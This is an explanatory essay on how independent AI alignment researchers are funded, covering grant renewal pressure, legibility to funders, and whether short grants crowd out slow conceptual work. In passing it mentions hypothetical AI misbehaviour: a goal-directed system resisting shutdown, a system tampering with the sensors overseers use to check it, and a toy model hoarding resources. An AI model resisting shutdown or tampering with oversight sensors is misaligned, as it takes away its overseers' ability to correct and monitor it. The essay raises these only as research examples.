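# Grant renewal, publishable posts and slow conceptual work in AI alignment

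## How independent alignment researchers are paid and what conceptual work is

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including future systems far more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, universities or nonprofit institutes. Others are independent grantees, who have no employer and live on grants that usually last six to twelve months. To continue the work, a grantee needs a further grant, called a renewal. The funder decides whether to award it after looking at the previous term.

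Researchers and grantmakers disagree about renewal pressure, which is the effect that needing to renew a grant has on what a grantee works on and publishes. They disagree most about its effect on conceptual alignment research, which is work on how to frame and define alignment problems. Researchers do this work mainly through argument and mathematics, and they can go a long time without producing anything an outsider would recognise as a result.

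### Who pays, how much and for how long

From 2017 until 2026, the obvious place for independent alignment researchers to apply for money was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It was a pool of charitable donations that grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, counts more than 820 LTFF grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $42,000. Some went to organisations and many to individuals. Large foundations mostly did not make grants this small. In a late 2024 appeal to donors, the LTFF put the minimum grant of most major funders in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, several times what one person needs for a year.

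Applicants to the LTFF filled in an open form. The fund worked in rounds until Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced a switch to rolling applications in *July 2021*. A handful of managers, most of whom worked mainly on research or on running organisations in the field, read the proposals. One manager usually investigated each promising application, and the others scored it. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's payout report for the sixteen months to that April, lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million. The managers accepted 37.4% of applications, or half of those that got past a first screening, and the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer.

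Grant sizes varied widely. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report describes several typical grants. Adam Shimi, who had recently finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science, received $60,000 for a year of independent research. John Wentworth received $35,000 to build tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the claim that very different minds will divide the world into the same concepts. Alexander Turner received $30,000 to formalise the problem of side effects, which is how to stop an AI system from doing damage not covered by its instructions. The fund had also given Turner $30,000 in 2020. It gave another $31,500 in 2022 to top up a fellowship, and by 2023 the managers had approved a year-long stipend of $220,000.

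Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, used a rule of thumb for the larger figures. He started from what the applicant could earn in industry and subtracted 30%. He also held that self-employed people generally need 20 to 40% more than employees because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By late 2024 a typical stipend was about $100,000 a year. Some stipends covered longer terms. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, received $100,000 for half of a two-year stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a long history of mathematical alignment work, paid the other half.

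When a grant runs out, the grantee gets no notice period or severance pay. They can ask for a renewal, try another funder, look for a job or leave the field. Good work does not guarantee a renewal, because the funder's own finances also change. Donations to projects of this kind fell in late 2022, and the LTFF raised its bar for funding. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that still cleared it.

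Other grants come with no expectation of renewal. Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation now called Coefficient Giving, runs a programme of career development and transition funding for individuals. The programme's grants for 2022 to 2024 came to $6,725,013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions*. Mathieu Putz, who works on the programme, said in an online discussion that grants are one-off by default and that most last less than a year, with PhD programmes as the main exception. When the programme funds independent research, staff sometimes tell the grantee that they are unlikely to renew. Putz thought the short terms reasonable because grantees know them when they accept, and he guessed that most grantees find a paid position in less than a year. That is probably fair for a software engineer moving into an AI safety job, but it is less reassuring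 for someone whose line of work few organisations hire for.

### The position in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in the summer of 2026 because its managers had other work they considered more valuable and had tired of legal friction. The fund's head explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grants to individuals were among the kinds that took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

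That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff where the LTFF relied on part-timers. Individuals can apply at any time, and EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000. The fund practises hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few large successes can make up for the failures. This approach could suit speculative research, but the fund's founders also argue that AI safety is now short of organisations, which matter because they can absorb large donations. They justify small grants largely by arguing that a first $25,000 can get a new organisation started. Theorists who want to work alone are eligible, but they don't seem to be the applicants the founders mainly have in mind.

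Most of the LTFF's last money went through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026. Evaluators rank applications in the order they would fund them, donors choose which evaluators to follow, and donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, and Lightcone Commons had settled its grants by November 2026. Individuals can apply, and the application form has only four required parts.

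In the first round, applicants were to wait two months after the deadline for a decision and up to another month for the money. Someone on a six-month grant would therefore need to apply for renewal by the halfway point, though applicants can edit their applications after submitting them. Habryka hopes to shorten the wait with monthly rounds and with "direct grantors", each of whom gets a budget from a donor to spend immediately at their own discretion.

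Coefficient Giving's transition programme is still open. *Career development and transition funding* lists examples of suitable plans. Apart from degrees and internships, these range from three months of study or exploration to a one-year sabbatical for a professor. Proposals can be up to 250 words, and staff aim to answer within six weeks. Since May 2026, they have temporarily been evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety.

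Smaller sources fill some gaps. Anyone can post a project on the website Manifund for donors to fund, but the Long-Term Future Fund pointed out in 2024 that no donor has to look at a given proposal and that everything in it is public. In July 2026 the site grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million funding round, which the blogger Scott Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. Its grants range from $5,000, which covers a few weeks of living costs, to $50,000.

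Most of the large new funding is not aimed at independent researchers. The Alignment Project, an international fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, has £27 million, and UK AISI reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round. OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million and listed conceptual approaches among the work it hoped to support outside the large AI companies. Coefficient Giving has begun offering up to $2 million to develop an idea for a new AI safety organisation and up to $20 million to build one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. The same post reports that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute and wants to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027, which may matter more to mathematically minded grantees. If such jobs become common, fewer people will depend on grant renewals.

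### Conceptual research, deconfusion and agent foundations

Discussions of conceptual research often use two other terms, deconfusion and agent foundations. Deconfusion is work meant to make a muddled question clear enough to state and attack precisely. People often pursue it through agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents, goals and optimisation are, as a basis for alignment. The subject is established enough that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who recommends grants to donors, gives organisations working on mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations their own heading (Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*).

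Goal-directedness is a good example of a confused question. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that an advanced system will have goals. One is that a system with a goal will resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. People can argue for years about whether this applies to a chess program or a chatbot without noticing that they mean different things by "goal".

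An obvious first definition of goal-directedness, borrowed from economics, is too broad because every system meets it. It counts a system as goal-directed if its behaviour maximises some utility function, a rule that gives every possible course of events a score. For any system, we can choose a function that gives a score of 1 to each course of events in which the system does exactly what it is disposed to do, and 0 to all others. A rock lying on the ground, for example, maximises the function that rewards lying on the ground. No conclusion about resisting shutdown can therefore follow from this definition.

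One repair is to require that the goal be much simpler to state than the behaviour it explains. "Win the game" is far shorter than a list of the moves a chess program would make in every position, so the program counts as goal-directed. "Stay put" is no shorter than a description of what the rock does, so giving the rock a goal adds nothing. This definition leaves open which language to measure length in and how well a system must pursue the goal to count. But those questions are narrower than the original one, and mathematicians can work on them. If one of the resulting definitions held up, researchers could ask which AI systems satisfy it and whether the shutdown argument follows.

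Shimi's $60,000 grant was partly for work on this question. Adam Gleave, who assessed the application for the Long-Term Future Fund, doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a formal definition that everybody accepted. Gleave still thought the attempt worth paying for, because it could reveal hidden assumptions and eventually lead to a more precise taxonomy of kinds of goal-directedness. Habryka gave a similar reason for funding Kosoy, whose research uses the mathematics of learning to study alignment. Relying heavily on other people's opinions, Habryka guessed that the work would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works and so help others choose between approaches to alignment. Habryka classed it as "Deconfusion Research". Such benefits would be real, but it is hard to say in advance what a grantee should have to show after six months.

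In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service and suggested questions to study. One was whether further training can improve a model's skill at defending computer systems while barely improving its skill at attacking them. In a typical experiment on this question, a researcher would download an open model, test both skills, train it on defensive tasks such as detecting intrusions, and test it again. One person could probably finish a small version in a few weeks. Whatever the final scores are, the researcher will have a table to publish and a finding to describe in the next grant application. Someone trying to define a goal has little use for the credits and may spend the same weeks discovering that a promising definition fails.

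### The Alignment Forum

Conceptual researchers have mostly published on the Alignment Forum, a moderated forum for alignment research. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where many more people can read them, comment and vote.

Forum posts became the usual form of publication for several reasons. Machine learning conferences favour new methods with experimental results, so a paper whose main claim is that a familiar question is badly posed fits them poorly. Peer review also takes months, a large part of a one-year grant, whereas specialists can criticise a post on the day it goes up. Academic credit matters less to people outside universities. Some useful kinds of writing also had no other outlet. Gleave praised Shimi's review of the literature on goal-directedness as an example of distillation, the clear restatement of existing research, which Gleave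 thinks universities and company laboratories reward too little.

Posts also became a track record. Shimi had published academic papers on distributed computing, but Gleave did not know that area well enough to judge them and relied mainly on impressions of Shimi's more recent writing about AI. This helps independent grantees, who have no supervisor or department to vouch for their work. It also means the same few people may read the posts and decide on the funding. Habryka, for example, was an LTFF manager for years and heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, has raised money for the Alignment Forum and now also operates Lightcone Commons.

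Critics of short renewable grants argue that people who must apply again within the year will favour work that gives them something to show by then, such as forum posts and quick experiments. They expect slow conceptual work to lose out, either because grantees give it up or because those who persist lose their funding. Defenders answer that writing up progress every few months forces researchers to turn vague ideas into claims that other people can test. They add that regular write-ups let funders see early when a line of work isn't making progress, so they can spend the money on someone else.

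## What makes research legible to a funder

Both sides of the renewal dispute describe research as legible or illegible. Research is legible if an outsider with little time, such as a grantmaker, can easily understand and assess it. But people apply the word to several different things, and often use "illegible" as if it meant slow, conceptual or unpublished.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how governments tried to make societies legible by arranging people and land in ways that made it easier to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and prevent rebellion. Early states knew very little about who their subjects were or what they owned. Permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers gave distant officials usable records.

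What is legible to one person may be useless to another. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott describes a small road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each name tells local people where the road goes. But several nearby towns have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs a more specific name, and the state calls it Route 77. In *Legibility as a relationship* (2020), MacIver generalizes the point by measuring illegibility as the work a particular observer must do to understand something. For example, a specialist might understand a page of mathematics in ten minutes, while a grantmaker might need a week.

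Scott also showed that officials can change things by trying to measure them. France once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. Peasants therefore built houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says the damage to rural health lasted more than a century. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of same-age spruce or pine, which were easy to count and fell. Timber yields were good for nearly a century before the soil gave out, so for decades officials saw little in their figures to worry them.

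A commenter in the online discussion *the way ea uses legible is not very legible* objected that effective altruists have changed the meaning of "legible". Scott was writing about simplifying a society to control it, while effective altruists usually just mean that something is easy to understand. That seems right, but the two meanings are close in grant renewals, because the funder trying to understand the work also decides whether it continues.

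### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), learned of Scott's idea from Elizabeth Van Nostrand's blog post *Seeing Like A State, Flashlights, and Giving This Year* (2016), which applied it to charities and recommended Tostan, a charity working on problems that don't lend themselves to randomised trials. In 2019 Van Nostrand added a note expressing doubts about Tostan and saying that the details were hard to articulate.

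Habryka set out the implications for grantmaking in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, while recommending $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR runs workshops on reasoning and has steered some participants into AI safety. Habryka contrasted CFAR with the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets and distributes them in poor countries. Donors can predict what the foundation will do next year and check whether it did it. Habryka then imagined a version of the foundation whose staff could spend the money on whatever they thought best, from deworming pills to political activism. Its donors would have to judge the quality of the staff's thinking, because they would have no single programme to evaluate.

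CFAR was more like the imagined charity, partly by choice. Habryka trusted its decisions, largely because of his experience with its leaders and events, and admitted that this evidence probably wouldn't convince anyone else.

According to Habryka, how legible an organisation must be depends on its donors. A charity that relies on small gifts from strangers must explain itself very quickly, while one with a few large donors can talk to them at length. Independent grantees are in between, since they may have only one funder, but its managers have hundreds of other applications to read.

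Habryka thought that making work legible, or easy to assess, helps an organisation gather evidence that holds up from several viewpoints, so it can be more confident that the work is having an effect. But once funders reward legibility, applicants have a reason to game it. They may show only favourable evidence or choose work that looks obviously good to donors. They may also stick to a plan because they promised it, even after thinking of a better one. Habryka believed that far too many organisations tried too hard to be legible, though CFAR tried too little.

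In the same round of grants, Lynette Bye, a productivity coach, received $23,000. She had published about 60 client testimonials, none of which mentioned anything negative. Habryka gave them little weight because an unbiased sample would have included some complaints. He much preferred the approach of another applicant, who had asked people to write to the fund anonymously.

Researchers can game a funder's criteria without being cynical. *Unconscious Economics*, a post that Habryka cited, points out that people drift towards whatever has brought them rewards before. Rewards also bring more money and influence to people whose habits happen to earn them. For example, a researcher who enjoys writing a clear post every month will do well with a funder who likes clear posts.

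The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2021) that having to explain themselves to outsiders can change the work experts do. Another philosopher, Onora O'Neill, had warned that experts would invent publicly acceptable reasons for their decisions. Nguyen thinks they may also avoid decisions they can't justify to non-experts. Charity Navigator, for example, long rated charities mainly by how little they spent on overheads, which pushed them to operate with too few staff.

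Nguyen expects the harm to be greatest when the audience is the general public. This is somewhat reassuring for alignment researchers, since most LTFF managers worked in or around the field. Still, a manager who understands machine learning may know nothing about the branch of mathematics used in a particular grant application.

### Five things a funder can assess

A funder may look at the importance of the problem and at an applicant's skill, plan, finished output and progress on unfinished work. Any of these can be legible without the others.

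For example, David Manheim's skill was more legible to Habryka than the value of Manheim's plan. In 2019 Manheim applied for $30,000 to study how governments and companies might behave as the risks from AI grow. Habryka was not excited by the project but trusted Manheim's judgement because of a public record that included a paper, blog posts and successful forecasting. Habryka recommended the grant and encouraged Manheim to work on whatever seemed best.

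John Wentworth, who received an LTFF grant to work on natural abstractions, advised newcomers to make both their skills and their plans legible. Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, described three routes to a grant, based on a rough model of Habryka's:

- The applicant writes an application that clearly shows an understanding of the alignment problem and a serious research strategy. Wentworth thought this was rare and difficult.
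- Someone the fund managers know and trust provides a reference.
- The applicant has already published writing online that shows the same understanding and strategy.

Wentworth expected most newcomers to need to post their writing online. Alignment researchers don't yet agree on how to frame their subject, so applicants have to explain why they chose their problem and methods as well as what they plan to do. Wentworth advised applicants to start their posts with examples, because even readers with technical training often skip dense mathematics.

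A reference lets a funder rely on someone else's assessment, which has risks. Scott describes outsiders who need a "local tracker" to find their way around an unfamiliar community and cannot independently tell when the tracker is manipulating them.

Wentworth's three routes all help a funder predict what an applicant will do. At renewal, the funder can also look at what the grantee has done, so output and progress matter more.

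Published work can still be hard for a funder to assess. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2024) uses "transparency" for making information available and "legibility" for making a decision easy to understand and to agree or disagree with. The AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers that received $41,000 from the LTFF in 2019, was transparent but not very legible in this sense. Everyone at its second camp had produced something, such as a paper or a code repository, which Habryka took as a very good sign. But no alignment researchers seemed to have commented on any of it, perhaps because much of it took a long time to read. Habryka remained unsure whether the camps were producing good work.

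Some conceptual outputs are easier to assess than others. Habryka recommended $10,000 for Joar Skalse partly because of a paper Skalse had co-written on mesa-optimisation. Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces an AI system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may not be the goal its developers intended. Habryka could explain why the paper was useful. It had introduced terms he kept using, and it had helped clarify whether systems like the Go-playing program AlphaGo could become dangerous if developers scaled them up. But Habryka didn't know exactly what Skalse had contributed, so the paper was easier to assess than Skalse's own skill.

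Specialists can sometimes judge progress on unfinished work that a funder can't follow. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 for about a year and a half of research on self-reference, using category theory and other abstract mathematics. The plan included regular reports to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who would give feedback and were better able than most grantmakers to judge unfinished mathematics.

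*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) links a safety problem's importance to its legibility. It calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it. They are then unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, until the problem appears to be solved. They may let a release go ahead without noticing a problem that is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Wei Dai concludes that solving legible problems may even be harmful, because it brings forward the release of powerful AI and leaves less time to solve illegible ones. Wei Dai also argues that making an illegible problem highly legible would be almost as good as solving it.

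Commenters questioned whether obvious problems make leaders hold back. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot Grok. Another objection was that legibility might be a fairly good guide to importance, in which case many neglected problems may be neglected for good reason.

Wei Dai thinks that funders are also more likely to miss problems that leaders can't recognise. A follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), includes funders among the people who may need a clearer explanation. But this mainly makes it harder to get a first grant, since funders are unlikely to pay anyone to study a problem if they can't see why it matters. Even when they are convinced that it matters, they may be unable to tell whether a grantee is making progress.

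### Slow, conceptual, unpublished and illegible

In this dispute, research is slow if it takes a long time to produce a result relative to the length of a grant. It is conceptual if it relies mainly on argument and mathematics, and unpublished if the public can't read it. Any of these can make research harder for a funder to assess, but none makes it illegible by definition. The table gives four hypothetical cases.

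| Case | Slow? | Conceptual? | Unpublished? | What may be hard to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long proof that is easy to check once finished | Yes | Yes | Until it is finished | Progress along the way |
| A conceptual post written in a week | No | Yes | No | Possibly nothing |
| A finished result kept private | Either | Either | Yes | The output, unless the funder can read it |
| An experiment whose relevance nobody can judge | No | No | No | The importance of the question |

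Suppose a mathematician spends two years proving that every AI system of a certain type will accept being switched off. After the first year, there may be nothing to show except failed attempts. Once the proof is finished, another mathematician or a proof-checking program may be able to confirm it quickly, which makes the finished proof much more legible to a funder than the progress was. However, checking the proof won't show whether any real AI system is of that type.

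Funders may also misjudge a finished result that they understand. The 2019 LTFF report quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who expects techniques that work in a safe AI to have very simple cores. Reviewers who hadn't spent five years struggling with the problem would feel they could have thought of the solution themselves. Yudkowsky worries that reviewers are more impressed by complicated mathematics, which gives researchers a reason to produce it.

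Conceptual work can also be quick. Wei Dai thought of the argument about legible problems on waking one morning and wrote about it that day, although the underlying concerns had probably guided Wei Dai's choice of problems for some time. Readers understood the post well enough to disagree with it in the comments. Elizabeth Van Nostrand considers being easy to argue with a virtue, separate from being correct.

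Conceptual work can be easier to judge than the alternatives. When Habryka reviewed Jess Whittlestone's work on AI policy in 2019, the conceptual side seemed much easier to evaluate than attempts to change popular views about AI.

A researcher may keep a finished result private because it could help someone build a dangerous system. The result may be just as legible to a funder as a published paper if the funder can read it in confidence, but it is harder to assess if the funder can't see it. Habryka, for example, was reluctant to defer to specialists in biological risks because so much of the reasoning behind their views was secret.

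Suppose a researcher trains a small AI model to play a simple game and finds that it hoards resources in most runs. Other people can read the results and repeat the experiment, but they may not know whether the finding applies to more advanced systems. The researcher still has a clear result to put in a renewal application, while a mathematician halfway through a proof does not, even if the proof would be much more valuable.

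The renewal argument is therefore about research that is slow compared with the grant and whose progress is illegible until it is finished. Conceptual research is more likely than experimental research to fit this description, because experiments usually produce some results along the way. But even a failed definition can count as legible progress. The rock example takes only a few sentences to explain and rules out an obvious definition of goal-directedness, so a grantee who discovered it after two months would have something useful to report.

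A grantee who is dissatisfied with every definition so far, but can't yet explain why, is in a much harder position. Writing about the difficulty might help the grantee think, but just publishing the notes wouldn't make the progress easier for a funder to assess.

The funder might renew the grant anyway because it can see the grantee's skill in earlier work. This helps established researchers more than newcomers, and it may not help them indefinitely. Habryka said that the grant to Manheim would probably not have happened without his record of public discussion, and that he would be fairly hesitant to recommend another if Manheim suddenly stopped taking part. This was one manager's view of one grantee, but it suggests that going quiet for a long time could be risky even for a researcher with a good reputation.

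## The argument that renewal favours quick, visible output

Critics of short grants argue in five steps that the need for renewal works against slow conceptual research:

1. Independent grantees depend on renewal to continue their work.
2. Funders renew grants when they can see progress.
3. Slow conceptual research shows less progress within a term than forum posts or small experiments do.
4. Grantees doing slow work therefore switch to something quicker, or lose their funding and leave.
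5. The research lost is worth more than the research gained.

The first four steps describe how funders and grantees behave. People in the field have said a fair amount about each of them, but almost nobody seems to have collected data. Someone could accept all four and still welcome the outcome, if most of the abandoned research would not have produced anything useful. The fifth step therefore depends on what slow conceptual programmes have produced, which is a separate question.

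### How far grantees depend on renewal

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held a public online session, *Ask Us Anything*, that December. One questioner had seen few second or third grants to individuals and worried that people would retreat to "safe" options such as academia when their money ran out. Adam Gleave, then a manager of the fund, replied that many of these grants paid for a career change or a one-off project, so most would not be renewed. Open Philanthropy's transition grants were also one-off by default.

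This is a good objection to the idea that renewal governs what most grantees do. An engineer who spends six months learning about AI safety and then gets a job never needs a second grant. But grantees who look for jobs may face some of the same pressure from employers. Gleave thought employers were right to be cautious about applicants who might turn out either very good or very bad, because firing people damages morale. A period of independent work lets such an applicant build a portfolio, but a researcher who has spent the grant term on a definition that doesn't yet work has little to put in one. An employer may be no better than a grantmaker at judging unfinished mathematics, so abolishing renewals would not solve this problem.

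Jobs were also scarce. Someone in the same discussion complained that entry-level posts in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence of a person's ability. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed and gave this as a reason for being excited about funding independent work. A board member of IGDORE, a virtual research institute, pointed out that such institutes can administer academic grants for people who otherwise work alone. However, academic funders usually want a doctorate and publications, which many independent alignment researchers don't have. The LTFF sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, but Gleave said it had no systematic way to help grantees find their next funding.

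Dependence on renewal is therefore most plausible for people who want to stay independent for years and work on a subject few organisations hire for. Gleave was wary of funding this group, thinking it hard to do great work independently, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of the other managers worried more about perverse incentives in established institutions, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent research. A theorist's chances may therefore have depended partly on which manager investigated the application.

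Even researchers with an excellent record can feel this dependence. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that some people had gone years without being refused a grant and still had to apply every year.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund wanted to see

A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) report *April 2019 grant recommendations* asked Oliver Habryka how the fund would follow up on its grants and what success would look like for each. Habryka replied that good follow-up required continuous engagement, which the managers didn't have time for, though they might one day hire someone half-time to do it. Until then, Habryka expected to evaluate past grants in detail when grantees reapplied. Habryka expected many to do so and thought the real stakes would lead to better evaluations.

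This was a sensible way to ration the managers' attention. It also made the renewal application very important, because that may have been the only time anyone at the fund looked closely at a grantee's work. A theorist who went wrong in the second month might not hear about it until the money was about to stop.

Gleave gave the clearest statement of the fund's renewal criteria. The fund was happy to renew a grant if the applicant had been making "strong progress" and independent work was still their best option. Gleave explained that the bar tended to be higher for renewals than for first grants because a hits-based funder will take a chance on a project but won't extend one that is clearly not working. The fund's latest renewals at the time included grants to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was first funded in April 2019, and Joe Collman, first funded in November 2019.

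A grantee can show strong progress without publishing it, for example by sharing rough notes with a fund manager. But Habryka and Gleave both described the fund's evaluation process as suited to small grants, and Gleave called it relatively lightweight. When a funder can spend only a few hours on a decision, a clear finished result probably counts for more than notes that take days to understand.

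The gap between "strong progress" and "clearly not working" is also wide. A mathematician eight months into a difficult proof may fit neither description. The managers did not say in that discussion what they would do in such a case, and the strength of the renewal argument depends heavily on the answer.

The fund's open-ended grants to Adam Shimi, David Manheim and Vanessa Kosoy show that its managers would pay for thinking without a promised product. These grants are weaker evidence about renewal, because a funder deciding on a first grant has no disappointing grant term to consider.

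Alexander Turner is a better case. The fund supported Turner repeatedly between 2020 and 2023, in growing amounts. It also gave John Wentworth a grant in 2021 and was still funding the work two years later. So conceptual researchers could get renewals. But Wentworth, at least, was also publishing constantly, which makes it hard to tell whether the fund was tolerating slow work or rewarding regular posts.

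The amount of money available matters too. Until about 2023, grantmakers could generally fund everyone they found promising and have some money left over, according to Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. Wentworth then heard that Lightspeed Grants, a funding round run from the same organisation as LessWrong, had received far more applications that showed basic promise than it could fund. The LTFF had raised its bar a few months earlier. When money is short, a grantee with nothing to show has to compete with people who have results, whereas a funder with money to spare only needs to be persuaded that the work is still worth trying.

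Requests to continue were sometimes close calls. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* gives fictionalised versions of grants that the fund's managers narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for someone continuing independent AI safety research. In a close call, even a modest published result could change the decision.

The managers also had to raise money themselves. In *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang described a handful of interesting grants, hoping to help donors decide whether to give. A fund that needs good examples for its donors has some reason to prefer research that an outsider can appreciate from a one-paragraph description. Donors thus put the same pressure on the fund that the fund puts on its grantees, though there is no direct evidence that this affected renewals.

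### What forum readers reward

By definition, slow research produces few visible results within a grant term. Whether conceptual research in general produces fewer than other work depends on what people count as a result. For independent grantees, the public record is largely forum posts, and some grantmakers valued such posts highly. When someone asked the LTFF's managers in 2020 how they would spend a billion dollars, one suggested putting perhaps $100 million over ten years into LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, including money for researchers who work primarily there.

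One LessWrong user complained that anyone who tries to do something specific has to meet a much higher standard than someone who talks in generalities. To illustrate this, the user invented posts about hunting for a target and gave each a plausible score. An essay on what "target" really means got 100 points and an allegory about targets got 500, while a post by someone who had hit the target got 40 and an honest attempt that missed got 5. This is nearly the opposite of what we might expect if the need to post crowded out conceptual work, since forum readers would then prefer experiments and concrete findings to ideas.

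Other users mostly agreed but offered less damning explanations. Far more people want to read about alignment than work on it, so a broad essay has a larger audience than a technical post, regardless of quality. Broad essays also seem more successful than they are, because people forget the many that drew little attention. One user, thinking mainly of other subjects, thought independent thinkers were drawn to framing problems because it carries more status than filling in the details. Another replied that alignment still lacks good ways of framing its problems, so a new framing may be what it needs.

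Readers respond differently to difficult mathematics. One reader described the posts on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning that Kosoy helped to develop, as hard to read and hard to discuss. Even people who finish them often say nothing because they don't feel competent to comment, and their silence discourages others.

Some conceptual work is quick to publish, which complicates the claim that writing posts displaces it. A clear essay about why a problem matters takes a week or two and may be very well received. The technical work needed to solve the problem takes much longer and may get only a few comments. Renewal pressure could therefore push a theorist away from trying to prove results and towards writing about which results are needed, and both would look like conceptual research in a list of publications.

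But votes may not matter much to funders. One regular author said that inconclusive literature reviews usually earned 40 to 70 points, far fewer than bold claims that later needed retracting. Yet people often asked to commission more reviews from this author, presumably because the dull ones had built a reputation for reliability. A grantmaker who knows the field could value a dense post in the same way. It is unclear how much attention, if any, the LTFF's managers paid to votes.

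### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) is the best-known recent statement of the idea that alignment researchers drift towards easy problems. Wentworth compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He assumes that most researchers are "streetlighting" and tries to explain why.

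Funding could produce this result by changing what researchers choose to do (an incentive effect) or by changing which researchers stay funded, even if none of them changes their choices (a selection effect). People who complain about short grants often mean the incentive effect, but Wentworth's main explanation is selection.

In Wentworth's story, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge spot the flaws. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has a few toy results and feels he is making progress,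 so he continues and funders keep paying him. Neither of them has tried to please a funder. When this happens across the field, most people end up working on problems that quickly produce something tangible.

Wentworth says the easy problems could still be the right ones under this model. The story is also less about grants than it first appears. Alice gives up because she has made no headway, and she might have done the same with a salary guaranteed for ten years. Wentworth mentions two other possible endings, in which she burns out or funders notice that she has no output and stop paying her. Only the last involves renewal, and Wentworth says the funders would be correct that she had no output.

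Alice has also learned something, and if she wrote up why each of her approaches failed, other researchers could avoid repeating them. Several commenters wanted people to publish more negative results for this reason. One of them had seen researchers in cognitive neuroscience waste a lot of effort repeating studies that others had tried but not reported.

Another commenter doubted that Alice was right to stop. The commenter argued that the theoretical objections to eliciting latent knowledge and debate fall well short of showing that they can't work, and that researchers too often give up at the first apparent obstacle. If so, selection may remove people from hard problems before anyone knows whether they are hopeless. But the same argument also supports Bob, whose small results might be adding up to something.

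Wentworth's other explanation doesn't involve money. Carol is also studying how to elicit latent knowledge, and she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In an extreme case nobody would ever detect the problem, so researchers couldn't fix it by trial and error. Carol briefly wonders whether some method could avoid relying on the sensors, but she sees nowhere to begin, flinches and goes back to an easier question. Afterwards she may tell herself that the easier version is a useful step, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks she usually doesn't consider the matter again, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

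If Carol flinches within seconds, her grant's end date is unlikely to be the cause. Longer funding might give her time to return to the problem, but it wouldn't make her want to. Wentworth's proposed remedies are consistent with this. The essay recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who are more likely to see a way into the hard problems, and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing field. It does not propose longer grants. The essay is often useful evidence that visible output wins, but much weaker evidence that renewal is the cause.

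Readers disagreed about whether people really flinch from hard problems. One pointed out that researchers can win respect by describing an important new difficulty, so they have a reason to look at hard problems. Another replied that people used to admit openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else and try to get it funded. A third, who teaches people how to think through problems, had noticed that students often go quiet when they get stuck, and believed they were doing the real work then.

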